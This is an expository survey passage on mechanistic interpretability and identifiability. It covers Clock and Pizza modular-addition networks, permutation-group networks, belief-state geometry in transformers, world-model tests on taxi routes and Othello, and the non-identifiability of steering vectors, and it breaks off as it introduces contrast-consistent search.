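Someone who sees only the final answers can't distinguish a perfect Clock network from a perfect Pizza network. The score each network gives the right answer does distinguish them, because it depends on the difference between the inputs in Pizza but not in Clock. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence by dividing the average spread of these scores among input pairs with the same difference by their spread across all pairs. A ratio near 0 means that the difference accounts for most of the variation.

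A second test compares how the score responds to small changes in each number's embedding. In Pizza, only the sum of the two points matters, so moving either point has the same effect. In Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other one is. The test computes the average cosine similarity between the gradients of the score with respect to the two embeddings, which is 1 if the gradients always have the same direction.

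| | Example Clock network | Example Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Learned | Fixed |
| Spread ratio | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.33 | 0.99 |

Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the Pizza network and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent.

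Networks do not always learn one of these two procedures. When Zhong and colleagues blended fixed with learned attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention rose, but some may combine the two procedures. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged their numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left largely unexplained.

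The Pizza explanation also left out how the ReLU layer doubles angles. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues established the doubling by trying every input. The paper interprets the layer as performing numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up samples.

### Two readings of networks that combine permutations

The integers modulo p form a group under addition. A group is a set whose elements can be combined, and those combinations undone, according to certain rules. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Two teams trained the same kind of network on groups like this second one and disagreed about what it had learned.

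*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with every candidate answer. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that its units rely on cosets, sets such as "all the rearrangements that move object 1 to position 3". A unit is inactive when the combined rearrangement belongs to its set, and when active it favours answers outside the set.

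Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had correctly described individual units. A smaller mathematical group, the six rearrangements of an equilateral triangle's corners, shows how this is possible. The triangle is centred at the origin, with corner 1 at (1, 0) and corners 2 and 3 at x = −1/2. Each rearrangement is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, so a 2 × 2 matrix can represent it.

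Suppose a unit records the horizontal position of corner 1 after a rearrangement. Its value is 1 for the two rearrangements that leave corner 1 in place and −½ for the other four. This value depends only on where corner 1 goes, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. It is also the top-left entry of the matrix, which fits the account of Chughtai and colleagues.

For five objects, the triangle becomes five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's weights have this form exactly when they have both properties the earlier teams noticed. They also described how the units work together, with at least one unit for each ordered pair of points. This explained why networks learn one four-dimensional matrix representation more often than another. The more common one permutes five points and needs only 5² = 25 units, while the other permutes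 ten points and needs 10² = 100.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove lower bounds on the real network's accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score is above the next highest. It then calculates the most that differences between the real and idealised networks' scores could reduce this lead. If the lead is 5 and the differences can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer.

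For about half of 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, the program guaranteed an accuracy close to 100 per cent. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to try every input. It gave no guarantee for most of the other networks, and inspection showed that many of these departed from the explanation. Some, for example, lacked units for certain pairs of points.

Wu and colleagues obtained no useful guarantee from the coset explanation for any network. They do not treat this as strong evidence against the explanation, because they may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a proof. They are also cautious about the interventions that Stander and colleagues offered in support of it, because repeating them on a network that could not fit the explanation gave results that pointed in the same direction. Passing those interventions is therefore weak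 evidence that the explanation is right.

### Clock and Pizza as one family

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, which is based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a whole number from 0 to 14 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If the remainder after division by 3 is 2, the number is 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If the remainder after division by 5 is 4, the number is 4, 9 or 14, so a number that meets both conditions must be 14.

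A prime has no factors to use in this way, so the network relies on approximate sets. With p = 7, some units might respond when the answer is 6, 0 or 1, which are neighbours on one circle. Others might respond when it is 3, 0 or 4, which are neighbours on a circle with the numbers in a different order. If both groups respond, the answer must be 0.

McCracken and colleagues proved that, under this description, a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of the modulus p is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the rest. As predicted, the number of circles in Clock, Pizza and simpler networks grew roughly as the logarithm of p, whether or not p was prime. They conjecture that networks trained on other groups will use exact or approximate cosets, but they did not test groups between the extremes of modular addition and permutations.

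Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the Clock and Pizza architectures also learn the same representations. They assume that the input to each unit in the first ReLU layer is

cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ′)

where α and β are the angles of the two numbers, and φ and φ′ are fixed shifts. If φ = φ′ in every unit, the inputs to these units depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle. They then fill a disc, as in Pizza. If the shifts are independent, the units keep the two points separate, and their inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives Clock's exact circle.

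The researchers examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For a single circle of numbers, the units of both networks formed a disc, and two dimensions explained over 99 per cent of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, although a small difference between the architectures remained and was statistically significant. In networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, the units formed a torus.

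These findings are good evidence that Clock networks do not have the exact sum of the angles before their ReLU layer, but they don't show that the two kinds of network are equivalent under every test. The gradient test moves an embedding slightly, to a point that doesn't represent any of the 59 numbers. Two networks can agree on all 59 numbers and still differ at points in between, just as x and x³ agree at −1, 0 and 1 but have different slopes at 0.

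### When two descriptions name one algorithm

Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm depends on which steps a description has to preserve. They are different algorithms if the description must specify whether the network multiplies or takes absolute values, but the same algorithm if it need only specify that the network combines approximate sets. McCracken and colleagues compare this with a search program, which can store its list of places to visit in different ways and still run the same search. If the description has to preserve only the answers, every network that solves the task runs the same algorithm.

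Each level of description is useful for different predictions. The approximate sets predict how many circles a network will need for a larger modulus. The distinction between Clock and Pizza predicts that if an engineer removes all but one circle, a Pizza network will fail on input pairs with certain differences, while a Clock network's accuracy will not depend on the difference.

Sun and Toneva also make equivalence depend on a chosen level of abstraction. They count two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. To allow for approximate equivalence, they measure the distance between the two sets of implementations, defined as the largest distance from any implementation to the nearest one in the other set. If the implementations were numbers, the sets {1, 2} and {2, 5} would be 3 apart, because 5 is 3 away from 2, the nearest number in the other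 set.

One test compares two networks without specifying the algorithm either one runs. It creates variants of each network by changing parts that don't contribute to the behaviour in question, so each variant should have the same interpretation as the original. It then checks whether the first network's representations are closer to those of its own variants or to those of the second network, and repeats the comparison starting from the second network. Closeness depends on how well a linear map can turn one set of representations into the other.

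If both networks have the same interpretation, their own variants should be closer about half the time. The score, called congruity, is

1 − |q₁ + q₂ − 1|

where q₁ and q₂ are the fractions of trials in which each network is closer to its own variant. It is 1 if both fractions are ½, 0.5 if both are ¾, and 0 if both are 1. The two fractions can also cancel. If one network's variants are always closer and the other's never are, congruity is 1 even though each comparison on its own separates the networks perfectly. Reporting both fractions would reveal this.

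Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks whose procedures they knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four procedures sorted the list and two counted its members. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures, so the test also reflected how similar different procedures were.

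Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect object identification task, in which the model must name the right person. Earlier studies had found similar circuits within each family but different ones across families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, compared with 0.13 between them. A few pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

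Another experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it labels parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all words and symbols, but significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which may depend more on grammar than on meaning.

The test reduces the need for interpretation but does not remove it. To create variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts belonged to the relevant circuit. For indirect object identification, they relied on other researchers' work to identify those parts. Their theorems also show that similar representations are weaker evidence when an interpretation is very abstract, because very different networks can implement it and the similarity of two of them is little evidence about the rest.

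### The same picture from different weights

Networks with the same outputs can also differ in how they respond to changes in their weights. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares networks that draw the same image but differ in this way.

Suppose two networks draw the same face, with two eyes of radius 3. In the first, a single weight of 3 sets the size of both eyes. In the second, each eye has its own weight of 3. Raising one weight to 4 enlarges both eyes in the first network but only one eye in the second. The original images are identical, so we cannot tell from them whether a network uses one weight or two to set the eye sizes.

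Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that standard training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if separate mechanisms do what one shared mechanism could do, as in the second network. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. In their example, the units that change the colour of a person's hair might also change the leaves in the background.

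According to *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), two representations can count as equivalent if only their outputs on ordinary data are compared, but not if their responses to interventions are compared too.

However, redundancy can be useful. The Pizza networks ran several copies of one procedure on different circles, which corrected errors that a single copy would have made. A network that draws one image is also much simpler than a language model, so it is weak evidence about how well language models organise what they learn.

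### When robustness restricts the representation

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out exactly how much the hidden representation in a two-layer linear network can vary without changing the function the network computes. These networks multiply an input by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden vector, then multiply that vector by W₂ to get the output. The theory assumes that the hidden layer is not a bottleneck and that the network has reached the lowest possible squared error on its training data.

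Many different hidden representations can achieve the same error. In one example, a network has to place items in a hierarchy, such as a family tree of categories. Braun and colleagues found weights that gave the right outputs while the items' hidden vectors formed the outline of an elephant. The similarities between these vectors therefore contained no information about the hierarchy.

Good performance on new data does not remove this freedom, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. The model y = abx, with ab = 6, shows the difference. If random errors with variance σ² disturb the input, the output error has variance 36σ² whichever pair (a, b) the network uses. If independent errors with that variance disturb a and b instead, the expected squared error at x = 1 is

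σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴

The first term is 13σ² for the pair (2, 3) and 37σ² for (1, 6). It is smallest, at 12σ², when a and b are both √6 or both −√6. Switching between these two settings flips the sign of each input's hidden value, but the product of the hidden values for any two inputs stays the same.

Braun and colleagues proved that, among the two-layer linear networks they studied that compute the same function, those most robust to independent noise in their weights have hidden vectors that are unique up to rotation and reflection. The similarities between these vectors, measured by dot products, are therefore identifiable. In the hierarchy task, these networks had more similar hidden vectors for items that were closer in the hierarchy.

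A penalty on large weights also makes the similarities unique. In y = abx, it selects the same two settings as weight noise. The two methods can select different similarities when a network has several inputs and some vary more than others, because weight noise favours first-layer weights that produce small hidden activations, whereas the penalty favours small weights. Similar training penalties could therefore explain why separately trained networks often have similar representations, even though the task does not require them to.

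This affects comparisons between networks, or between networks and brain recordings, which often test how well a linear map can predict one system's activations from the other's. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, the result depended more on which kind of solution each network had than on whether the two networks computed the same function. The activations of a network with a richer representation could accurately predict those of a network that did a different task.

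ReLU networks can also compute the same function in different ways, although no complete theory covers them. Braun and colleagues trained one to classify handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class, though its exact outputs could have changed. In separate tests, they rescaled units, duplicated them, or added unused ones without changing the outputs at all. These networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise was added to their weights. Duplication did less harm than the other changes because the errors in the copies partly averaged out.

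A shared mechanism is not always more robust to weight noise than a fractured one. Suppose random errors with variance σ² disturb the weights that set the size of the eyes in the two networks that draw a face. The expected total squared error in the two eye radii is 2σ² in both networks. The only difference is that the eyes stay the same size as each other in the network with the shared mechanism.

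## Histories that count as the same predictive state

Two states of a single machine can be observationally equivalent, just as two networks can. Suppose a machine reads a string of 0s and 1s, counts the 1s modulo 4, and outputs only whether the count is odd or even. Its internal states are 0, 1, 2 and 3. States 0 and 2 both give the output "even", and each further 1 flips both outputs, so no continuation can distinguish them. States 1 and 3 are equivalent for the same reason. Merging each pair would reduce the four states to two without changing any output.

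If the machine must also report whether the count is divisible by 4, states 0 and 2 give different reports immediately. States 1 and 3 still give the same report, but after one more 1 they become states 2 and 0, whose reports differ. The machine therefore needs all four states. Whether two states are equivalent depends on what the machine has to report, and a difference between them may appear only after more input.

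### From finite machines to probabilities

In the 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem about this kind of merging. Let L be a set of strings, such as those with an odd number of 1s. Two strings s and s′ are equivalent if, for every continuation x, either both sx and s′x belong to L or neither does. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a machine with finitely many states can recognise L if and only if there are finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such machine has one state for each class, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. Recognising strings with an odd number of 1s takes two states. Recognising properly nested brackets takes infinitely many, because any number of brackets can be open at once and each number requires a different ending.

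An observer who sees only the reports can therefore identify the smallest machine but not the actual one, which might have four states when two are enough. Histories also merge into larger classes if the observer can try fewer continuations. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents with limited resources, in which histories merge if no test the agent can run separates them. In the second counting example, an agent that could not supply another 1 would merge states 1 and 3. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that, for one class of transformers, there is a unique smallest machine whose states are equivalence classes of this kind.

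In ordinary text, continuations are more or less likely rather than allowed or forbidden. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, therefore puts two pasts in the same causal state if they give the same probability distribution over all futures. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning researchers arrived at a similar idea by defining a state by what it predicts instead of assuming a hidden variable.

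Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next, because no other part of the cycle can produce 0 followed by 1. An observer who sees 10 has seen either the fixed 1 and a random 0, or a random 1 and the fixed 0, with equal probability. In both cases, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the two histories belong to different predictive states, because the token after next is certain to be 0 if the observer saw 01 and has only a 25 per cent chance of being 0 if the observer saw 10.

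The engineer Rudolf Kalman proved a related result in the 1960s for linear systems, whose states are lists of numbers. If two such systems respond identically to every input, and neither has more dimensions than it needs, then an invertible linear map turns the states of one into those of the other. For example, let h start at 0, let u be the input at each step, and let y be the output:

h → ½h + 3u, y = 2h

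h → ½h + u, y = 6h

Both systems give the same outputs, although h is three times as large in the first. Rescaling h leaves the factor ½ and the product 3 × 2 = 1 × 6 unchanged. The unknown scale of h is the same linear ambiguity as in the embeddings of models with identical predictions. If the state also included a second number that never affected the output, states that differed only in that number would be equivalent, and we could merge them by removing it.

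### Belief states in a small transformer

Shai and colleagues used computational mechanics to predict what they would find inside a trained transformer. They generated text with a hidden Markov model, a process whose hidden states change at random and influence the visible tokens. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the state has a 90 per cent chance of staying the same and a 5 per cent chance of moving to each of the other two. The process then emits the token that matches the new state 85 per cent of the time, and each of the others 7.5 per cent of the time.

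A belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after seeing the tokens so far. Let η be the current belief, written as a row vector, and let T_x be the matrix of probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. The new belief is

η′ = ηT_x / (ηT_x**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of seeing x. An observer with no information starts at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and an A changes this to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first number to about 0.97, whereas a B would give about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

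Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. For Mess3, the points from all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and 64 numbers per position, and recorded its final-layer activation a for every possible input. They used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that brought Wa + c as close as possible to the correct beliefs. The points Wa + c reproduced the fractal.

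A regression on 64 coordinates has some freedom to produce a desired pattern, so Shai and colleagues ran controls. When they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, it did almost as well. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions improved. They also assigned the beliefs to the wrong histories, which preserved the overall fractal but broke its link with the inputs. The regression then mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

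Mess3 has a weakness as a test, because its next-token probabilities alone determine the belief. For example, the probability that the next token is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the first hidden state. The team therefore also trained a transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but an observer must remember it to predict the third. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction.

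No single layer of the second network represented these beliefs well, but the activations of all its layers together did. Distances between the represented beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This comparison favours the beliefs, because the researchers had fitted the regression to them. But it still shows that the network's activations distinguish histories that have the same next-token predictions.

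Good predictions don't require a linear representation of beliefs. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, which solves the XOR process perfectly without such a representation. The linear geometry is therefore an empirical finding about trained networks that nobody could have inferred from their outputs alone.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network used its representation of beliefs. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested this in large language models prompted with sequences generated by hidden Markov models. The belief state was linearly decodable from the activations, and intervening on it changed the next-token predictions. But next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so, as the paper acknowledges, the interventions may have worked by changing only the part of the belief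 that determines those probabilities. A better test would swap beliefs that give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens, such as the beliefs after 01 and 10 in the earlier example.

### The smallest model depends on which models are allowed

Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same text, so even complete knowledge of a process doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. The smallest model is a natural choice, but its size depends on whether the model has to generate the text or predict it. Three hidden states are enough to generate Mess3, while an ideal predictor of Mess3 moves among infinitely many beliefs about the hidden state.

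The smallest model also depends on the class of models allowed. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) compares three classes. In all three, each new token determines a matrix that multiplies a vector, and the result gives the probabilities of what comes next. In a classical model, the vector is a list of probabilities over hidden states. In a quantum model with one qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, the vector corresponds to a point in a ball. In a "post-quantum" model, the vector can lie in other convex shapes.

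The possible beliefs over n hidden states form a shape with n corners. A disc has no corners, which is roughly why a finite classical model may be unable to reproduce a process whose beliefs lie in one. One such process, Bloch Walk, requires infinitely many classical hidden states but only one qubit. Another process, Moon, has no finite classical or quantum model, but a three-dimensional post-quantum model generates it exactly.

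Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on text from Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon. A linear map with a constant term turned the trained networks' activations into the expected shapes, but it fit poorly for networks with random weights. In transformers and one kind of recurrent network, cosine similarities between pairs of beliefs matched the theory with an R² of at least 0.99. For Bloch Walk and Moon, the R² was only 0.36 to 0.56 with beliefs from a classical approximation based on the last three tokens. This is a weak comparison because the approximation does not generate the same process.

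The networks ran on ordinary computers, and "quantum" describes only the shape of the set of beliefs. Riechers and colleagues explain that this shape depends on the process, not on the model that generated it, and is unique up to a linear transformation. The dimension of the space of predictions is therefore identifiable from the text, but the number of hidden states is identifiable only if the class of models is specified first.

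### Taxi routes and Othello

An investigator does not need to look at a model's activations to test whether it merges the right histories. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "east", on a map with 4,580 intersections. Two rides that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination share the same valid continuations, so a model that had learned the map would treat them alike.

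Researchers had usually tested such models by checking whether the next token was valid. A model that passed this test perfectly would have a perfect map, but one that passed it almost perfectly may still have a map that is far from perfect. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a column fills up on one of them.

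The researchers therefore compared longer continuations, counting a continuation as accepted if the model gave every token in it a probability above 1 per cent. In their compression test, they took two histories that lead to the same state and checked whether the model accepted the same continuations after both. In their distinction test, they took histories that lead to different states and looked for the shortest continuations that are valid after only one of them. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of true distinctions that the model makes.

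| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random taxi routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic Othello games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three taxi models chose a valid next turn almost 100 per cent of the time, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in at least 91 per cent of cases. The model trained on random routes had a perfect compression score in comparisons of one-step continuations, but its score fell to 0.50 with longer ones.

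The compression test is strict, because one mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. If each continuation independently had a 97.7 per cent chance of matching, the score would be only about 0.50. But Vafa and colleagues found that their results changed little with the number of samples, which suggests that mismatches were more common than in this example.

The low scores of the models trained on shortest routes are harder to interpret. The test histories were random walks, which those models had not seen in training, so the scores partly measure how the models handle unfamiliar input. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes a similar limit of computational mechanics, which does not predict whether or how a network will generalise to states that never occurred in training. Unfamiliar input can't explain the 0.50 score of the model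 trained on random routes.

Unfamiliar histories can also make a model's routes invalid. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of turns with other valid turns, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. The model trained on random routes produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time even when they replaced half the turns.

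In Othello, merging histories that reach the same board is correct for predicting which moves are legal. It may be wrong for predicting which move a tournament player will choose, since the opening could be evidence about who is playing. A good predictor of tournament games might therefore keep such histories apart. This probably doesn't fully explain the compression score of 0.00, because the tournament model also had trouble making legal moves. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its moves with other legal ones, only 66 per cent of its games were fully legal.

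*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) applies a similar test to search problems. It pairs the current state of a search with a different history and checks whether the model's predictions change.

### What a model learns next

In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how models generalise when they learn a new task. In the simplest version of the method, they randomly assign each state a label of 0 or 1, train the model on a few labelled histories, and see how it labels others. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the model generalises by state, it should give histories in the same state the same label each time, and often give different labels to histories in different states.

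This test does not depend on how a network stores the state. For example, an Othello board can be described by which discs are black and white, or by which belong to the current player and which to the opponent. Probes give different results for the two descriptions, but two boards that are the same under one description are also the same under the other.

Models trained on Othello tended to generalise according to the legal next moves instead of the full board. They therefore tended to merge boards that allow the same next moves, much as the first counting machine merges 0 and 2. In another experiment, a transformer predicted planetary orbits accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that varied with the data they used.

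These results concern what a model learns easily, which its current predictions do not determine, as with the rescaled ReLU networks. A model could therefore fail the test even if its original predictions were perfect.

If a model has merged two kinds of case, it may struggle to separate them later. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, first gave language models examples of a broad rule in modular arithmetic, leaving out one subtype. They then taught the models a different answer for that subtype while repeating the earlier examples. The models often extended the broad rule to the missing subtype, but when they learned the exception, they also changed answers that should have stayed the same, as one would expect if they used one internal state for both kinds of case. However, the evidence is behavioural, and Park and Choi acknowledge that identifying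 such states would require analysing the models' activations.

### Different prompts, different activations

Transformers almost never give two different histories exactly the same activation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, under certain conditions, any two different prompts have different final activations with probability one. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient steps with sizes between 0 and 1. The network's components must also be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU have but ReLU lacks.

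The proof treats the squared distance between the activations of two prompts as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in. For example, w² − 1 is zero only at w = 1 and w = −1. Finding one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations therefore shows that randomly drawn weights will also do so with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues construct a setting in which, if the prompts differ before their last token, an attention head copies information from the first position where they differ. They then show that gradient steps change the distribution of possible weights, but the probability of identical activations stays zero.

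They also compared 100,000 prompts (about five billion pairs) in trained models and found no two with the same final activation in any of the models tested. In GPT-2 Small, they recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each exactly from the activations at one layer. Their method tries possible tokens at each position until the activation matches, so it needs the activations at every position, not just the last. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that individual parts of a transformer are not invertible for arbitrary inputs, so claims about invertibility must be restricted to a certain set of inputs, such as real text.

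If an activation determines the whole prompt, it also determines the belief that an ideal observer would form from that prompt. A flexible enough probe could therefore find belief states in a network that never computed them, just as flexible alignment maps found algorithms in untrained language models. This is why the evidence from Shai, Riechers and their colleagues depends on using only linear maps and comparing the results with those from untrained networks.

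Merging can therefore only be functional, meaning that two activations count as the same state if their difference doesn't affect later predictions. Even functional merging is rarely exact. If the differences between a model's unembeddings span all its dimensions, any two different final activations give different odds for some pair of tokens. This follows from the argument that Roeder and colleagues used for embeddings.

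Researchers therefore have to decide how large a difference to ignore, but being within a tolerance of each other is not an equivalence relation. With a tolerance of 0.01, a probability of 0.500 matches 0.508, and 0.508 matches 0.516, but 0.500 does not match 0.516. The 1 per cent threshold in the taxi experiments avoids this problem by sorting continuations into accepted and rejected, but it puts probabilities of 0.0099 and 0.0101 on opposite sides.

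## Steering vectors and truth probes

A language model gives almost every prompt a different activation, so researchers often summarise the model's state by its position along a single direction. They might call one direction the model's politeness and another its belief that a statement is true. They support the first claim by adding the direction to the activations and checking whether the text becomes more polite. They support the second by checking whether the position along the direction matches whether the statement is true. Both claims depend on how many other directions would pass the same test.

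### Steering and the null space

To steer a model, researchers replace the activation h at some layer with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. They often compute v by running the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and averaging the differences between the activations.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that v is not identifiable. To first order, steering changes the logits by αJv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of h. The null space of J consists of the vectors n for which Jn = 0. Adding such a vector to v doesn't change the first-order effect, because J(v + n) = Jv. So if the null space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many steering vectors have the same first-order effect. For example,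 if a layer has two coordinates and the only logit is 2h₁, then J = (2, 0), and with α = 1 the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) both raise the logit by 2.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they steered the model on 100 new prompts, first with v and then with v plus a random vector perpendicular to v, and used a classifier to score the text. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For example, averages of 0.60 and 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.2 give d = 0.1. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible.

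### Are the random vectors really invisible?

The mathematical argument has a gap. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they produce the same outputs on every prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt. If J is (2, 0) for one prompt and (0, 3) for another, each null space contains nonzero vectors, but only the zero vector lies in both. Even for a single prompt, the null space may contain only the zero vector. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every coordinate of the layer. Since the vocabulary is much larger than the layer, the rank of J can equal the layer's width, as Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge in their appendix.

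Venkatesh and Kurapath argue in the appendix that the effective rank is much lower in practice. They estimate it from how activations vary across 200 prompts, and find only 57 to 63 effective dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama. But 200 activations can span at most 200 dimensions, so at least 95 per cent of the space would show no variation whatever the later layers did. And a direction in which activations never vary can still affect the output, as the dormant neuron did in the earlier three-neuron network. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not directly check whether the directions without variation are the ones that don't affect the output.

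Their own measurements suggest that the random vectors were not in the null space. In one test, they added a random vector as long as v and measured how far the logits moved. To first order, a null-space vector would not have moved them. In Qwen, the random vector moved the logits 85 to 105 per cent as far as v had moved them from their unsteered values. In Llama, it moved them 54 to 84 per cent as far.

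The paper instead emphasises that the logits for v are closer to those for v plus the random vector than to those for a different random vector alone. In Qwen, the first distance was 0.67 to 0.73 times the second. A model equally sensitive to every direction would give about the same ratio, 1/√2 or 0.71. This is because adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as v moves the activation by that length, whereas replacing v with an unrelated vector of that length moves it by about √2 times as much.

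The classifier scores may have stayed similar because the random vectors changed aspects of the text other than the trait, or because steering barely changes the scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with the direction in which the activations for the contrasting prompts varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, yet d was only 0.19. Such a small difference would be easy to explain if neither vector changed the scores much. They say that steering reliably changes behaviour, but the values of d they report compare two steered conditions. A small d between those conditions tells us little unless steered text scores very differently from unsteered text.

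In another test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to higher variance in the classifier scores, but d is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, so for a given difference, more variance makes d smaller.

In a decisive test, researchers would compute J for many prompts and look for directions that have almost no effect on any of them. They would then add to v a vector of the same length from this shared null space and check that the logits stay the same on new prompts. They would also need results for unsteered text, for v alone and for the added vector alone, using a measure that clearly separates v from no steering. If the test succeeded, the equivalence class would be v plus the shared null space, and the part of v perpendicular to that space would be identifiable up to scale.

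Even without a null space, successful steering would not show that a vector represents politeness. Many texts are equally polite, so vectors with different effects on the logits can raise a politeness score by the same amount. One such vector might mainly make the text more formal.

### Contrast-consistent search

Testing whether a direction represents belief is even harder, because nobody has a list of a model's beliefs to use as labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using the logical fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

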